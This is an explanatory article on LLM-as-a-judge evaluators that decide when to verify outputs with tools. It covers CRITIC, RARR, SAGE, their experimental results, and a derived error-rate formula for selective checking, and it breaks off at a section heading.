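# Language models that decide when to check another model's output with tools

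## What the generator, the evaluator and the tools each do

A large language model (LLM) writes text in reply to a prompt. Since about 2023, developers have also used LLMs to assess text, mostly text from another model, a practice usually called LLM-as-a-judge. The generator is the model that writes the response, and the evaluator is the model that assesses it. An evaluator acts as a judge when it returns a score or a preference, and as a critic when it returns written feedback. A pointwise judge scores one response on its own, while a pairwise judge picks the better of two.

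Before giving a verdict, some evaluators can run a search, execute code or call some other outside program (a verification tool) and use the result. For each response, such an evaluator can either give a verdict at once or call a tool first, and this choice is the decision to check. Checking every response is slow and expensive, and a bad search result can spoil a verdict that would have been right. But an evaluator that never checks has to rely on what it learned in training. Many systems therefore use selective checking, which means they call tools on some responses and not others. Researchers disagree about who or what should choose those responses.

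LLM judges became common because the alternatives were slow or crude. Human readers cost money and often disagree. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU count the words that a text shares with a reference answer, but a good open-ended reply may share very few. Language models offered another option because they can apply a written rubric to any number of responses, according to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

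The most visible use of evaluators' verdicts is comparing models. In *Skill-Use* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents follow the rules of a "skill" (a packaged set of instructions), a judge model reads the record of what an agent did and answers one yes/no question about one rule. Developers also use verdicts as rewards during training and let judges pick the best of several candidate responses, as Xu, Chen and colleagues note in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A generator can also use a critic's feedback to revise its output, as in *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023).

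The effect of a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. When comparing models, random errors partly cancel over many responses. Systematic errors are more dangerous in training, because if the judge reliably accepts a certain kind of mistake, the generator is rewarded for making it. In revision, a mistaken objection can lead the generator to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### What the text leaves out

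Without tools, an evaluator sees only the question, the response, and perhaps a rubric or a reference answer. In the survey by You and colleagues, this is $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $\hat{y}$ is the verdict, $x$ is the item being evaluated, and $C$ is the accompanying context. If neither $x$ nor $C$ contains the fact that decides the verdict, the evaluator has to recall it from memory or guess.

Sometimes the verdict depends on a fact about the world, such as whether a program runs or whether an agent saved the file it claims to have saved. Reading a program carefully often shows whether it works, but less often than one might hope. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports on five models that judged, without running tests, whether short programs met their written requirements. The models rejected many correct programs, and the problem became severe when the prompt was more elaborate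 than a simple request for a verdict. They accepted buggy programs less often, though the rate was still considerable for some pairs of model and benchmark.

A strong recent model has the same problem. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), gpt5.3-codex judged formal specifications (exact statements of what a program must do) that it had written for problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Of the 527 specifications that compiled, 191 failed the benchmark's tests, and the model accepted 49 of those, about a quarter. It also rejected 26 of the 336 that passed. Some of those 26 rejections may be correct, since a specification can pass every available test and still be wrong. The 49 acceptances are clearer errors, because each of those specifications failed a concrete test case.

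In other cases the deciding fact is recorded somewhere, but the model hasn't learned it. You and colleagues give the example of checking a drug dosage against current prescribing information, which may not have been in the judge's training data or may have changed since its training ended. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) had judges without search mark answers as right or wrong, and compared their verdicts with those of a GPT-4 grader that was given the reference answers. When GPT-4o mini judged its own answers, it agreed with the grader 86% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only 59% of the time on FreshQA, which *SAGE* used to test for outdated knowledge. The grader is itself imperfect, and these are old models. Newer ones are trained on more recent facts, but their training also ends on some date.

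Neither kind of failure shows in the verdict. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) call such failures silent because the judge gives no indication that its verdict is unreliable. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) suggest that the judge then relies on writing style. A human or machine annotator that can't follow the code, or misses the one false statement among many, may prefer the response that reads better.

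### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a user asks when a museum's new exhibition opens and what tickets will cost for three adults at £17.50 and two children at £8.75. The generator replies that the exhibition opens on 14 October and the tickets cost £70. The total is correct. The date was correct when the generator's training ended, but the museum has since moved the opening to 21 October, so an evaluator should reject the response.

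The evaluator first reads the question and the response, which contains two claims that could be false, the date and the total. Its unaided verdict is the one it would give from this reading alone. Here that is probably "correct", since the date looks ordinary and the total is right.

The evaluator then decides what to check, and it can easily miss something. Language models have a reputation for bad arithmetic, so the evaluator may well send the total to a code interpreter. It has less reason to doubt the date. If it checks only the total, it will confirm the £70 and accept a wrong response, with a successful check to support it.

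If the evaluator decides to check the date, it has to choose a tool and write a query. The code interpreter is useless for this, so the evaluator needs a search engine. The query's wording matters because a search for "exhibition opens 14 October" will tend to find old pages that repeat the old date. In SAGE, the search-using judge of Badshah and colleagues, the model writes its first query from the question alone, without assuming that the response is correct.

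The evaluator then reads the result. Each SAGE query returns up to three search results, which the model condenses into a summary. One result might be a spring press release that gives the date as 14 October, and another the museum's own page, which gives 21 October. The search engine doesn't determine which date is current, so the evaluator has to, and it can get this wrong. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their fact-checking tool relies on the language model's reading of the search results.

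Two conflicting pages are a good reason to check again with a narrower query. Systems differ in when they stop checking. SAGE runs for a fixed number of rounds. After each round, the model notes whether the evidence supports the response, contradicts it or is inconclusive, and the next query builds on that note. Xu and colleagues train a judge that alternates between reasoning, writing code and reading the code's output until it is ready to answer, making at most three tool calls.

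Finally, the evaluator gives its verdict. A judge would mark the response as incorrect, or prefer another response with the right date. A critic would write that the opening date has changed and that the total needs no correction. Some evaluators may also abstain and pass the case on, usually to a person.

### The survey's definition of an agentic judge

You and colleagues write this sequence in notation. The state $s_t$ is everything the evaluator has at step $t$, which at the start is the response and its context. The policy $\pi$, whether a trained model or a written list of instructions, chooses an action based on the state, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$. The tool or other source that the action calls on, $\Omega$, returns an observation, $o_t = \Omega(a_t)$. The update $u$ adds the observation to the state, giving $s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$. When the process stops at step $T$, the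 function $g$ produces the verdict from the final state, $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$. In the museum case, the first action might be the search for the opening date, its observation the two conflicting pages, and the next state the original response together with those pages.

An agentic judge, on their definition, constructs its verdict through explicit checks and uses the results. At least one step has to obtain evidence, test a particular claim, or reconsider a judgement in the light of another check's findings. Five copies of a model that each score the response and then vote do not qualify, since nobody has checked anything. A system that runs the same web search before every verdict does. So a judge can be "agentic" in this sense without deciding anything for itself: the policy may prescribe every step, and the stopping point may be fixed or may depend on what turns up. (In an earlier version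 of the survey, You and colleagues had ranked judges in three stages of growing autonomy, from procedural through reactive to self-evolving. The later version separates the question of whether a judge checks from the question of what controls its checks.)

The tools themselves are mostly familiar ones. Among 34 tool-using judges that the survey's authors coded by hand, 17 execute code, 13 search the web and 8 search a local store such as a document collection. The survey then sorts the ways of selecting a tool into four kinds, which look like this in the museum case:

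| Kind of selection | What leads to a tool call | In the museum case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rule | A signal named in advance, such as the subject area or the type of answer | Every date goes to the search engine and every total to the code interpreter |
| Evidence-triggered | The evidence so far is too weak for a verdict | The evaluator begins with the text alone, finds no support for 14 October, and searches |
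| Observation-guided | The result of an earlier call | The two conflicting pages prompt a second search, for a notice of the change |
| Active probing | The need for an observation that the initial context doesn't contain | The evaluator opens the booking page and tries to select 14 October |

You et al. present these four kinds as progressively more adaptive. Their comparison on shared benchmarks found no uniform advantage for agentic judges, so a more adaptive evaluator is not necessarily more accurate. The four kinds also apply to different decisions. Fixed rules and weak evidence can determine whether the evaluator calls a tool at all. Observation-guided selection begins only after the first call returns a result, and active probing mainly concerns what sort of check to run.

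### Who decides

"Too weak for a verdict" leaves open who says so, and on this point the designs part ways.

Findeis and colleagues let the evaluator decide when to use tools. A language model answers set questions about each response, such as whether it might benefit from running code, and the system falls back on an ordinary judge if no tool seems useful. Xu and colleagues train the judge with reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts, which can teach it when running code helps. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* searches the web only when the uncertainty of the unaided verdict exceeds a statistical threshold, which Badshah and colleagues set on cases with known answers. The remaining option is a rule fixed in advance. VerifiAgent, a system in the survey, chooses its checks by the type of reasoning involved, and SAGE searches for every response.

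The boundaries between these aren't sharp. A threshold is also a rule fixed in advance, but it applies to a number from the evaluator's own output, so it can only be as good as that number. A rule that sent every date to the search engine would have caught the museum's change of plan however confident the evaluator was, but it would also have sent every correct date.

### One model in two roles, or two models

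The generator and the evaluator may be separate models, or one model with two different prompts. CRITIC uses the same model to draft an answer, criticise it with the help of tools, and revise it. *Skill-Use* uses the same strong external judge for all the agents it compares, to avoid "same-family bias".

When the same model is both generator and evaluator, both roles rely on the same learned information. If the generator wrongly gives 14 October as the exhibition's opening date, the evaluator will confirm the error unless it uses tools. The SAGE results show some sign of this. On FreshQA and AmbigQA (a set of ambiguous questions), each of the three judges without search was least accurate on its own model's answers. On FreshQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro was 65% accurate on its own answers, 68% on GPT-4o mini's and 83% on GPT-3.5's. This is weak evidence because the gaps are often small for samples of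 300 questions, the pattern doesn't hold on the other three datasets, and answers from a model that makes subtler mistakes would be harder for any judge to mark.

A separate evaluator also doesn't necessarily have better knowledge than the generator. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tests a method in which the judge first answers the question, then uses its answer as a reference. This improved the verdicts when the judge's answer was right but made them worse when it was wrong, because a judge that is confident in a wrong answer will penalise a generator that got it right. A museum evaluator relying on even older information, such as a September opening date, might reject 14 October, but it would also reject 21 October.

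## The CRITIC method of 2023 and what its experiments showed

CRITIC uses the same model to write an answer and to check it, so when the model misremembers a fact, the correction has to come from a tool. Gou and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Microsoft released the method in May 2023 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. They tested whether a model could correct its own answers without further training if it could search the web or run code. They also ran the same procedure without the tools, and that comparison has remained more useful than the method.

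Some months earlier, Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) had built *RARR*, a system that searches for evidence about a finished text and then revises it. A language model turns the text into a list of questions, the system searches Google for evidence on each one, and the model compares the evidence with the text. It edits the text only if the two imply different answers to the question. So RARR always searches, and the model decides whether to edit.

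On long answers to factual questions, the system's edits raised an automatic score for how well the evidence supported the text from 45.6 to 54.9. When Gao and colleagues removed the comparison between evidence and text, so that every piece of evidence led to an edit, the score reached only 50.6 and the edits changed more of the original wording. On a set of reasoning questions, removing the comparison made no difference to their combined score. In one example without the comparison, a passage said that ocean currents had brought the crown-of-thorns starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The search returned a page about ballast water as a route for invasive species in general, and the system replaced the currents with ballast water, although the page didn't contradict the passage.

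### The loop, line by line

Gou and colleagues use $x$ for the question or task, $\wp$ for a prompt containing worked examples, $\mathcal{M}$ for the model, $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of tools, $n$ for the maximum number of rounds, and $\oplus$ for joining pieces of text.

1. The model writes a draft, $\hat{y}_0 \sim \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{M}}(\cdot \mid \wp \oplus x)$.
2. In round $i$, it uses the tools to write a critique of the current answer, $c_i \sim \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{M}}(\cdot \mid \wp \oplus x \oplus \hat{y}_i, \mathcal{T})$. The tool's output becomes part of the critique.
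3. If the critique concludes that the answer is correct, the loop ends and returns $\hat{y}_i$.
4. Otherwise the model writes a new answer with the critique in view, $\hat{y}_{i+1} \sim \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{M}}(\cdot \mid \wp \oplus x \oplus \hat{y}_i \oplus c_i)$, and the next round begins.
5. After $n$ rounds the loop returns $\hat{y}_n$, which no critique has examined.

In the museum case, the critique would contain the query about the opening date, the text of the page that gives the date as 21 October, and the conclusion that the draft is out of date. The model would then rewrite the draft with this critique in its context.

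The experiments used a slightly different stopping condition. For factual questions, the loop ran for at most three rounds and ended early if the answer stayed the same for two corrections in a row. The worked examples in the prompt always end with an answer, which repeats the draft if the critique found nothing wrong, so in practice the model accepted an answer by repeating it.

For mathematics, the prompt encouraged changes more strongly. One worked critique finds a program correct and then rewrites it anyway to make it easier to read. Such a rewrite can accidentally fix an error that the critique missed. In one problem, 20% of a dance class take contemporary dance, 25% of the remainder take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. The draft program gave 55% for hip-hop, and the critique wrongly concluded that the code was correct. The loop as written above would have stopped there, but the model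 rewrote the program and got the right answer, 60%.

### How much the model decided

Gou and colleagues suggest that worked examples could teach a model to pick its own tool. In their experiments, however, they assigned one tool to each task: Google for factual questions, a Python interpreter for mathematics, and Perspective, a Google service that scores text for toxicity.

The model had the most freedom on factual questions. It wrote the queries, read the results and chose whether to search again, up to a limit of seven interactions. It did not formally have to search, but every worked example in the question-answering prompt includes searches, usually first for the question and then for the proposed answer, and a model that imitates the examples will do the same. In the terms of You and colleagues' survey, a fixed rule supplied the tool, and the model chose later searches by observation-guided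 selection.

Those later searches could be quite sensible. Asked for the chief fire officer of Hertfordshire, the model drafted "Darryl Keen". A search returned a page on which Keen had held the post until July 2021. The model then searched for a successor and found that Alex Woodman had taken over in September 2021. (The dataset still listed Keen as the only right answer, so the better answer scored 0.33 out of 1.)

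On the other tasks, the model did not decide whether to check. The interpreter ran every program and Perspective scored every text. A template then turned the highest of Perspective's scores into a sentence such as "The text has 39% toxicity of insult". The toxicity loop also stopped by a fixed rule, when the overall score fell below 10%. CRITIC therefore checked everything, so its experiments can't show whether a model would choose the right cases to check.

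### Three sets of experiments

Gou and colleagues mainly tested gpt-3.5-turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, and collected its outputs between January and April 2023. The scores for factual questions are F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, and the scores for mathematics are the percentage of problems solved. Lower toxicity scores are better.

| Task | Draft | Critique without tool | Critique with tool | With tool, wrong drafts only |
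| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AmbigNQ (ambiguous questions) | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 | 79.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 86.6 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 | 56.9 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
| TabMWP (problems about tables) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |
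| Toxicity probability | 0.192 | 0.223 | 0.040 | – |

**Factual questions.** Gou and colleagues drew 500 questions from each of the three datasets. The model drafted an answer by reasoning step by step from memory. The search tool then returned up to 400 characters from the top web page for each query. The version without the tool used the same prompt, including the search queries, but the model wrote the "evidence" itself. On AmbigNQ, the version without the tool raised F1 by 3.0 points, and real search results added another 7.6.

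The gain was much smaller on TriviaQA, where the model already answered most questions correctly. Sampling ten answers and taking the most common one, without search or critique, scored 81.3, compared with 81.7 for CRITIC.

The comparison may also be unfair, because the model wrote its draft from memory but could use Google for the critique. Some of the improvement might come from letting the model search at any stage. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection against RARR, though it classes CRITIC as fair. Gou and colleagues also tested CRITIC on drafts that the model had written with the help of search, using a prompting method called ReAct, which meets the objection. CRITIC then raised F1 from 64.8 to 72.2 on AmbigNQ and from 69.8 to 81.8 on TriviaQA, but F1 on HotpotQA barely changed (50.2 before, 50.0 after). The TriviaQA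 gain is weaker evidence that checking a finished answer adds something to searching beforehand, because the ReAct drafts there scored over nine points lower than drafts from memory. The AmbigNQ gain is better evidence.

For each mathematics problem, the model wrote a short Python program, and the interpreter returned the program's result or an error message. In the version without the tool, the model reread its program without receiving either.

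Most of the improvement on GSM8k came from rereading, which raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.0%. The interpreter added only 1.2 points, or about 16 of the 1,319 problems. Chance could explain much of that difference, since the revisions involved random sampling. An older model, text-davinci-003, improved only with the interpreter. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 72.2% with the interpreter and fell to 68.3% without it.

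An interpreter is a limited check here because it shows only what a program does, and a program that solves the wrong problem can still run without errors. To catch the mistake, the model has to recognize that the output makes no sense for the problem, or reread the problem and find what it missed.

On SVAMP, CRITIC lowered the accuracy of text-davinci-003 from 84.0% to 80.7%, with or without the interpreter. Since 84% of the model's programs were already right, it had many more chances to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one.

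To test toxicity, Gou and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 1,000 harmless openings that tend to draw offensive continuations from language models. The toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one continuation scored above 50%. It fell from 0.192 to 0.040 with Perspective's feedback, but rose to 0.223 when the model estimated the toxicity itself.

This is the largest effect in the paper, but Perspective both supplied the feedback and scored the result. The experiment shows that the model can revise a text to improve its score on a given measure, but not that a person would find the text less offensive, especially where Perspective's scores are wrong. Revision didn't always improve the score steadily either. In one failure case, the score fell from 0.339 to 0.255 in the second round, then rose to 0.629 in the third.

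### The oracle setting

The last column of the table shows results from what Gou and colleagues call an oracle setting, in which CRITIC revises only the drafts that are wrong according to the answer key. This raises F1 on AmbigNQ from 74.9 to 79.9 and accuracy on GSM8k from 78.2% to 83.9%. On SVAMP, the accuracy of text-davinci-003 rises to 91.0% instead of falling to 80.7%. So the model could repair many of its wrong programs, but without the answer key it lost more by changing right ones than it gained from those repairs.

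The gap between the two settings measures what the model loses because it can't tell which answers need correcting. This is different from the value of knowing when to call a tool. Calling a tool on a correct answer takes time and money but does no other harm unless the model then changes the answer. In the oracle setting, correct answers skip both the tool and the revision, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

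The appendix's GSM8k results point to two sources of the gap between ordinary CRITIC and the oracle version. Ordinary CRITIC turned 41 of the 956 correct drafts into wrong answers, which lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. The remaining 2.6 points must come from wrong drafts that the oracle version repaired and the ordinary version didn't. The answer key probably helps the oracle version by showing when to stop, so a right answer from the second round can't be lost in the third. Random variation between runs may also contribute.

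Gou and colleagues also used the oracle setting to test whether critiques help more than extra attempts alone. For comparison, they had the model write several new answers from scratch instead of revising, and used the answer key to select the best. With gpt-3.5-turbo, revision with critiques scored an average of 3.3 points higher than new attempts, counting only exact matches with the reference answer. On TriviaQA it scored slightly lower (80.9% against 82.0%).

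None of the oracle figures can be achieved in practice, because they depend on knowing the correct answers, and a user who already had those would not need a critic. Kamoi and colleagues call such settings unrealistic for this reason and do not count them as evidence that models can correct themselves.

### Detecting wrong answers without revising them

An appendix to the CRITIC paper describes an experiment closer to ordinary judging. The model answers a question, writes a critique using search, and then labels its answer "absolutely correct", "probably correct", "probably wrong" or "absolutely wrong" without revising it. Gou and colleagues combined the probabilities $p_i$ that the model assigned to the four labels into one confidence score, $\sum_i w_i p_i / \sum_i w_i$, with weights $w_i$ running from 4 for "absolutely correct" down to 1. They counted an answer as correct if its F1 was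 above 0.6.

They compared this with a judge that accepts everything, and with an earlier method, Self-Eval, in which the model decides from memory whether its answer is true. The figures are the percentage of correct verdicts:

| Judge | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts every answer | 53.2 | 86.4 | 40.9 |
| Self-Eval, from memory | 62.5 | 83.8 | 54.0 |
| CRITIC, with search | 73.0 | 88.2 | 76.5 |

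Self-Eval, which judges answers from memory, did worse than accepting every answer on TriviaQA and worse than rejecting every answer on HotpotQA, which would have been right 59.1% of the time. CRITIC, which uses search, did better than Self-Eval on all three datasets, by a wide margin on HotpotQA and by very little on TriviaQA. Some of this advantage may come from reasoning rather than search, because CRITIC's prompt has the model write out its reasoning before choosing a label, whereas Self-Eval's goes straight to true or false.

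Gou and colleagues' results suggest a milder conclusion than their own, which is that language models don't know what they know. The model's verdicts from memory were poor, but the spread of its answers held a good deal of information about which ones were wrong. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). CRITIC scored between 0.81 and 0.83. A method without tools, which samples 20 answers and counts how many agree with the original, scored 0.760 on AmbigNQ, 0.745 on TriviaQA and 0.831 on HotpotQA, where it equalled CRITIC. A system that decides when to check could use this agreement between answers.

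This experiment is the only one in the paper where the model really decides whether to check an answer. To reduce computation, Gou and colleagues had the model first consider whether an answer was plausible. It labelled implausible answers "absolutely wrong" without a search and searched only for plausible ones. This risks rejecting answers that should have been searched, as one of the worked examples in the prompt illustrates. The question asks for the date when Washington last won the Stanley Cup, and the answer given is 2018. That answer is treated as implausible because a year is not a specific date, so it never reaches the search engine.

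### What went wrong after a check

A second appendix sorts the errors by kind. For GSM8k, Gou and colleagues went through the full test set:

| Error in the draft program | Number | Repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistaken reasoning, such as a misread question | 281 | 26.7% |
| Unreasonable output, such as a negative number of people | 61 | 57.4% |
| Syntax error | 17 | 35.3% |
| Error while running | 4 | 25.0% |
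| All | 363 | 32.2% |

CRITIC was best at correcting visibly absurd answers. It was much less successful with mistaken reasoning, which made up over three quarters of the wrong drafts and left nothing unusual in the interpreter's output. In total, it repaired 117 programs on GSM8k and spoiled 41, or 4.3% of those that had been right, for a net gain of 76. At the same rates, it would break even with drafts that were about 88% correct and lower accuracy above that level.

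The researchers read a sample of 100 HotpotQA cases. False or misread facts made up 36% of the errors in the drafts and 7% of those that remained after CRITIC. Refusals to answer for lack of evidence rose from 2% of the errors to 12%, and correct drafts that CRITIC had made wrong accounted for another 10% of the remaining errors. Because there were fewer errors after CRITIC, these percentages don't measure how often each kind occurred. In 49% of the remaining errors, the answer was marked wrong only because the reference answer was ambiguous, wrong or out of date. The F1 scores in the main experiments therefore understate how often the revised answers were right.

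Two of the failures show how a check can go wrong after the model has decided to make it. One question asks in which city the Tennessee Volunteers' football conference is based. The draft answer was Birmingham, and the search confirmed that the conference has its headquarters in Birmingham, Alabama. The model then wrongly concluded that the question was about the team and changed the answer to Knoxville. The other question asks how many track and field titles Americans won at the 1904 Olympics. The draft answer was 22, but the correct answer is 21. Five searches produced nothing useful, and the model withdrew its answer. Gou and colleagues regard withdrawing the answer as proper behaviour for a truthful system, although the F1 score was zero.

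### What later work has confirmed and overtaken

The central finding about tools has held up fairly well. Kamoi and colleagues reviewed research up to May 2024 and concluded that self-correction works where reliable outside feedback is available. They found no convincing case of a model improving its answers on general tasks through prompted feedback from a language model alone. They count CRITIC without tools among the negative results, which fits its results on factual questions and toxicity better than those on mathematics. On TabMWP, gpt-3.5-turbo gained 12 points without the interpreter and text-davinci-003 gained 20.

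CRITIC's fixed choice of tool is now old-fashioned, because judges such as the one Xu and colleagues trained decide when to run code. The models in its experiments are also long out of date, and drafts have improved so much that the balance between revisions that repair them and revisions that spoil them has shifted.

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested eleven correction methods, including CRITIC and RARR, in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* They used newer models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 100 questions from each dataset. RARR improved the average score on all seven datasets, though on one of them by less than a point. Another method, Reflexion, lowered the average score on five of six datasets when it ran without tools but raised it on all six when it had them.

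CRITIC lowered average accuracy on GSM8k from 86.5% to 77.5%, but raised it from 80.0% to 81.8% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. If CRITIC had fixed and spoiled answers at the rates Gou and colleagues observed, GSM8k accuracy would have stayed roughly the same from that starting point. The nine-point fall means that it spoiled at least a tenth of the right answers, more than twice the share in the original experiment. The exact figure is not very reliable, because the samples are small and the average covers models of very different strength. Tie and colleagues also found that models already trained to reason gained little from any of the added correction methods and took considerably longer with them.

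## How the decision to check sets the error rate

CRITIC checked every answer, so its results depended on how often a check repaired a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one. An evaluator that chooses when to check can also make mistakes in that choice, by skipping a check it needed or running an unnecessary one. The formula derived below shows how these mistakes combine. The derivation is original, although several papers from 2026 use similar ones.

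Let $e$ be the share of responses on which the evaluator's unaided verdict is wrong. When this verdict is wrong, the evaluator calls a tool with probability $h$ (the recognition rate), and the check corrects it with probability $r$ (the repair rate). When the verdict is right, the evaluator calls a tool with probability $f$ (the needless-check rate), and the check makes it wrong with probability $s$ (the corruption rate).

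A wrong verdict becomes right only if the evaluator checks it and the check works. This has probability $hr$, so the verdict stays wrong with probability $1 - hr$. A right verdict becomes wrong only if the evaluator checks it and the check misleads it, which has probability $fs$. The final error rate is therefore

$$E = e(1 - hr) + (1 - e)fs$$

The first term covers the original errors that remain because the evaluator never checked or the check failed. The second term covers the errors that checking introduced. The evaluator checks a share $eh + (1 - e)f$ of the responses.

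### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator judges 1,000 responses and, without tools, gets 200 of them wrong ($e = 0.20$). Checking with tools corrects 80% of the wrong verdicts and makes 5% of the right ones wrong ($r = 0.8$, $s = 0.05$).

| Evaluator | $h$ | $f$ | Checks made | Wrong verdicts that survive | Right verdicts that checks spoil | Final error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
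| Never checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 20% |
| Checks everything | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 40 | 40 | 8% |
| Poor judge of its own need | 0.3 | 0.2 | 220 | 152 | 8 | 16% |
| Checks at random, same number | 0.22 | 0.22 | 220 | 165 | 9 | 17.4% |
| Good judge of its own need | 0.9 | 0.1 | 260 | 56 | 4 | 6% |

Checking every verdict cuts the error rate from 20% to 8%, and the checks themselves introduce half of the remaining errors. The evaluator with poor self-knowledge checks 220 verdicts, but only 60 of those verdicts are wrong. A random selection of 220 would have included 44 wrong verdicts, so the evaluator's self-knowledge lowers the error rate by 1.4 percentage points compared with checking at random.

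The evaluator with good self-knowledge beats blanket checking with about a quarter of the checks. It skips 20 wrong verdicts, 16 of which a check would have repaired. But it also leaves 720 right verdicts alone, and checks would have spoiled 36 of those. In general, selective checking is more accurate than checking everything when

$$(1 - e)(1 - f)s > e(1 - h)r$$

With these numbers, even an evaluator that never made a needless check would have to recognise more than three quarters of its wrong verdicts to meet the condition. Below that level, selective checking saves money but is less accurate than blanket checking. If checks never turned a right verdict into a wrong one ($s = 0$), selective checking could at best match the accuracy of blanket checking.

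The values of $r$ and $s$ here are plausible but generous. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a system that passes doubtful cases to a stronger judge, GPT-6, instead of a tool. On the JudgeBench benchmark, GPT-6 was right on 60 of the 75 cases that the first judge got wrong, which gives $r = 0.8$. It was wrong on 9 of the cases that the first judge got right, or about 3% of them, based on the paper's other figures.

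Web search can do much more damage. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had models describe people, places and other entities with and without a search. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, searching improved 44% of the descriptions that had scored low or middling for factual accuracy and worsened 32% of those that had scored high. These rates are for descriptions rather than verdicts, and an improved description may still contain errors. But if checking corrected 44% of a judge's wrong verdicts ($r = 0.44$) and spoiled 32% of its right ones ($s = 0.32$), checking everything would raise its error rate from 20% to 37%.

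The same experiment shows how much choosing well when to search could raise the score. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it searched every time. Picking the better of the two results for each question would have given 0.94, with searches on 39% of questions. The 0.94 is an upper bound, as Wu and colleagues say, because it requires knowing both results in advance. It is also inflated by chance, since one run will sometimes beat the other by luck.

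When the number of checks is fixed, accuracy depends clearly on the signal used to select them. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), 75.8% of outputs were accurate without verification. Verifying the 10% that looked most suspicious by length raised this to 79.2%, hardly more than random selection would have achieved. Selecting by per-token entropy, a measure of how unsure the model was about each next piece of text, raised it to 81.7%.

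Researchers sometimes measure how well an evaluator chooses what to check by its hit rate, the share of checks that find an error. *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification* (2026) uses this measure for a system with a limited budget for slow checks such as unit tests. In the worked example, the hit rate is 27% with poor self-knowledge and 69% with good self-knowledge. The hit rate alone can mislead, because an evaluator that checks only one obviously broken response scores 100%. The paper acknowledges this problem and also reports other measures.

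### When one check is worth its cost

The formula describes many responses together, but the evaluator has to decide about one at a time. Let $q$ be the probability that the unaided verdict on this response is wrong, $c$ the cost of a check, and $L$ the loss from a wrong verdict. Without a check the expected loss is $qL$. With one, it is

$$c + \left[q(1 - r) + (1 - q)s\right]L$$

Checking is better when this is smaller than $qL$, which rearranges to

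$$q > \frac{c/L + s}{r + s}$$

If the loss from a wrong verdict is fifty times the loss from running a check, $c/L = 0.02$. With $r$ and $s$ as before, the threshold is $0.07/0.85$, or about 8%. It is this low because skipping a check on a wrong verdict loses $0.78L$ on average, while checking a right verdict loses $0.07L$, about an eleventh as much.

Setting $c$ to zero would lower the threshold only to 5.9%, because a check could still spoil a right verdict. The same expression gives CRITIC a break-even point of about 12% wrong drafts on GSM8k, based on a repair rate of 32.2% and a corruption rate of 4.3%. If $c/L$ is as large as $r$, a check isn't justified however doubtful the verdict is.

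*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for models that answer questions. A model should call a tool only if the gain in the probability of a right answer exceeds the extra cost, scaled by the reward for being right. An evaluator might therefore reasonably accept a 5% risk of error about a museum's opening date, while the same risk about a drug dosage would justify a search. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that act on stored information. A score that measures only uncertainty can't determine the best decision, because that decision also depends on the stakes.

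*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule for a system with two verifiers. The first scores each response, and the second, which takes more resources to run, gives a verdict that counts as the truth. The best policy accepts responses with high scores, rejects those with low scores, and uses the second verifier for those in between. The threshold above gives the same pattern. If it is 8%, an evaluator should check whenever its estimated probability that the response is correct lies between 0.08 and 0.92. At 0.97 it will accept without checking, and at 0.03 it will reject without checking, with a 3% risk of error either way. If wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections, the upper limit moves closer to 1.

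The proof assumes that the cheap verifier is calibrated, so that 70% of the responses it scores at 0.7 are correct. The scores also have to be sharp, which means that many of them lie close to 0 or 1. An evaluator that reported a 20% risk of error on every verdict in the worked example would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give no basis for choosing which ones to check.

In a Sudoku experiment, Kiyani and colleagues' system solved 43.1% of puzzles with 2.87 resource-intensive checks per puzzle. Checking every step solved 44.2% with 5.32. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the lightweight scores were less decisive, the reduction in checks was smaller. The system reached 60% accuracy with 2 resource-intensive checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy and 2.8 checks when it always checked.

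### Why overconfidence does harm twice

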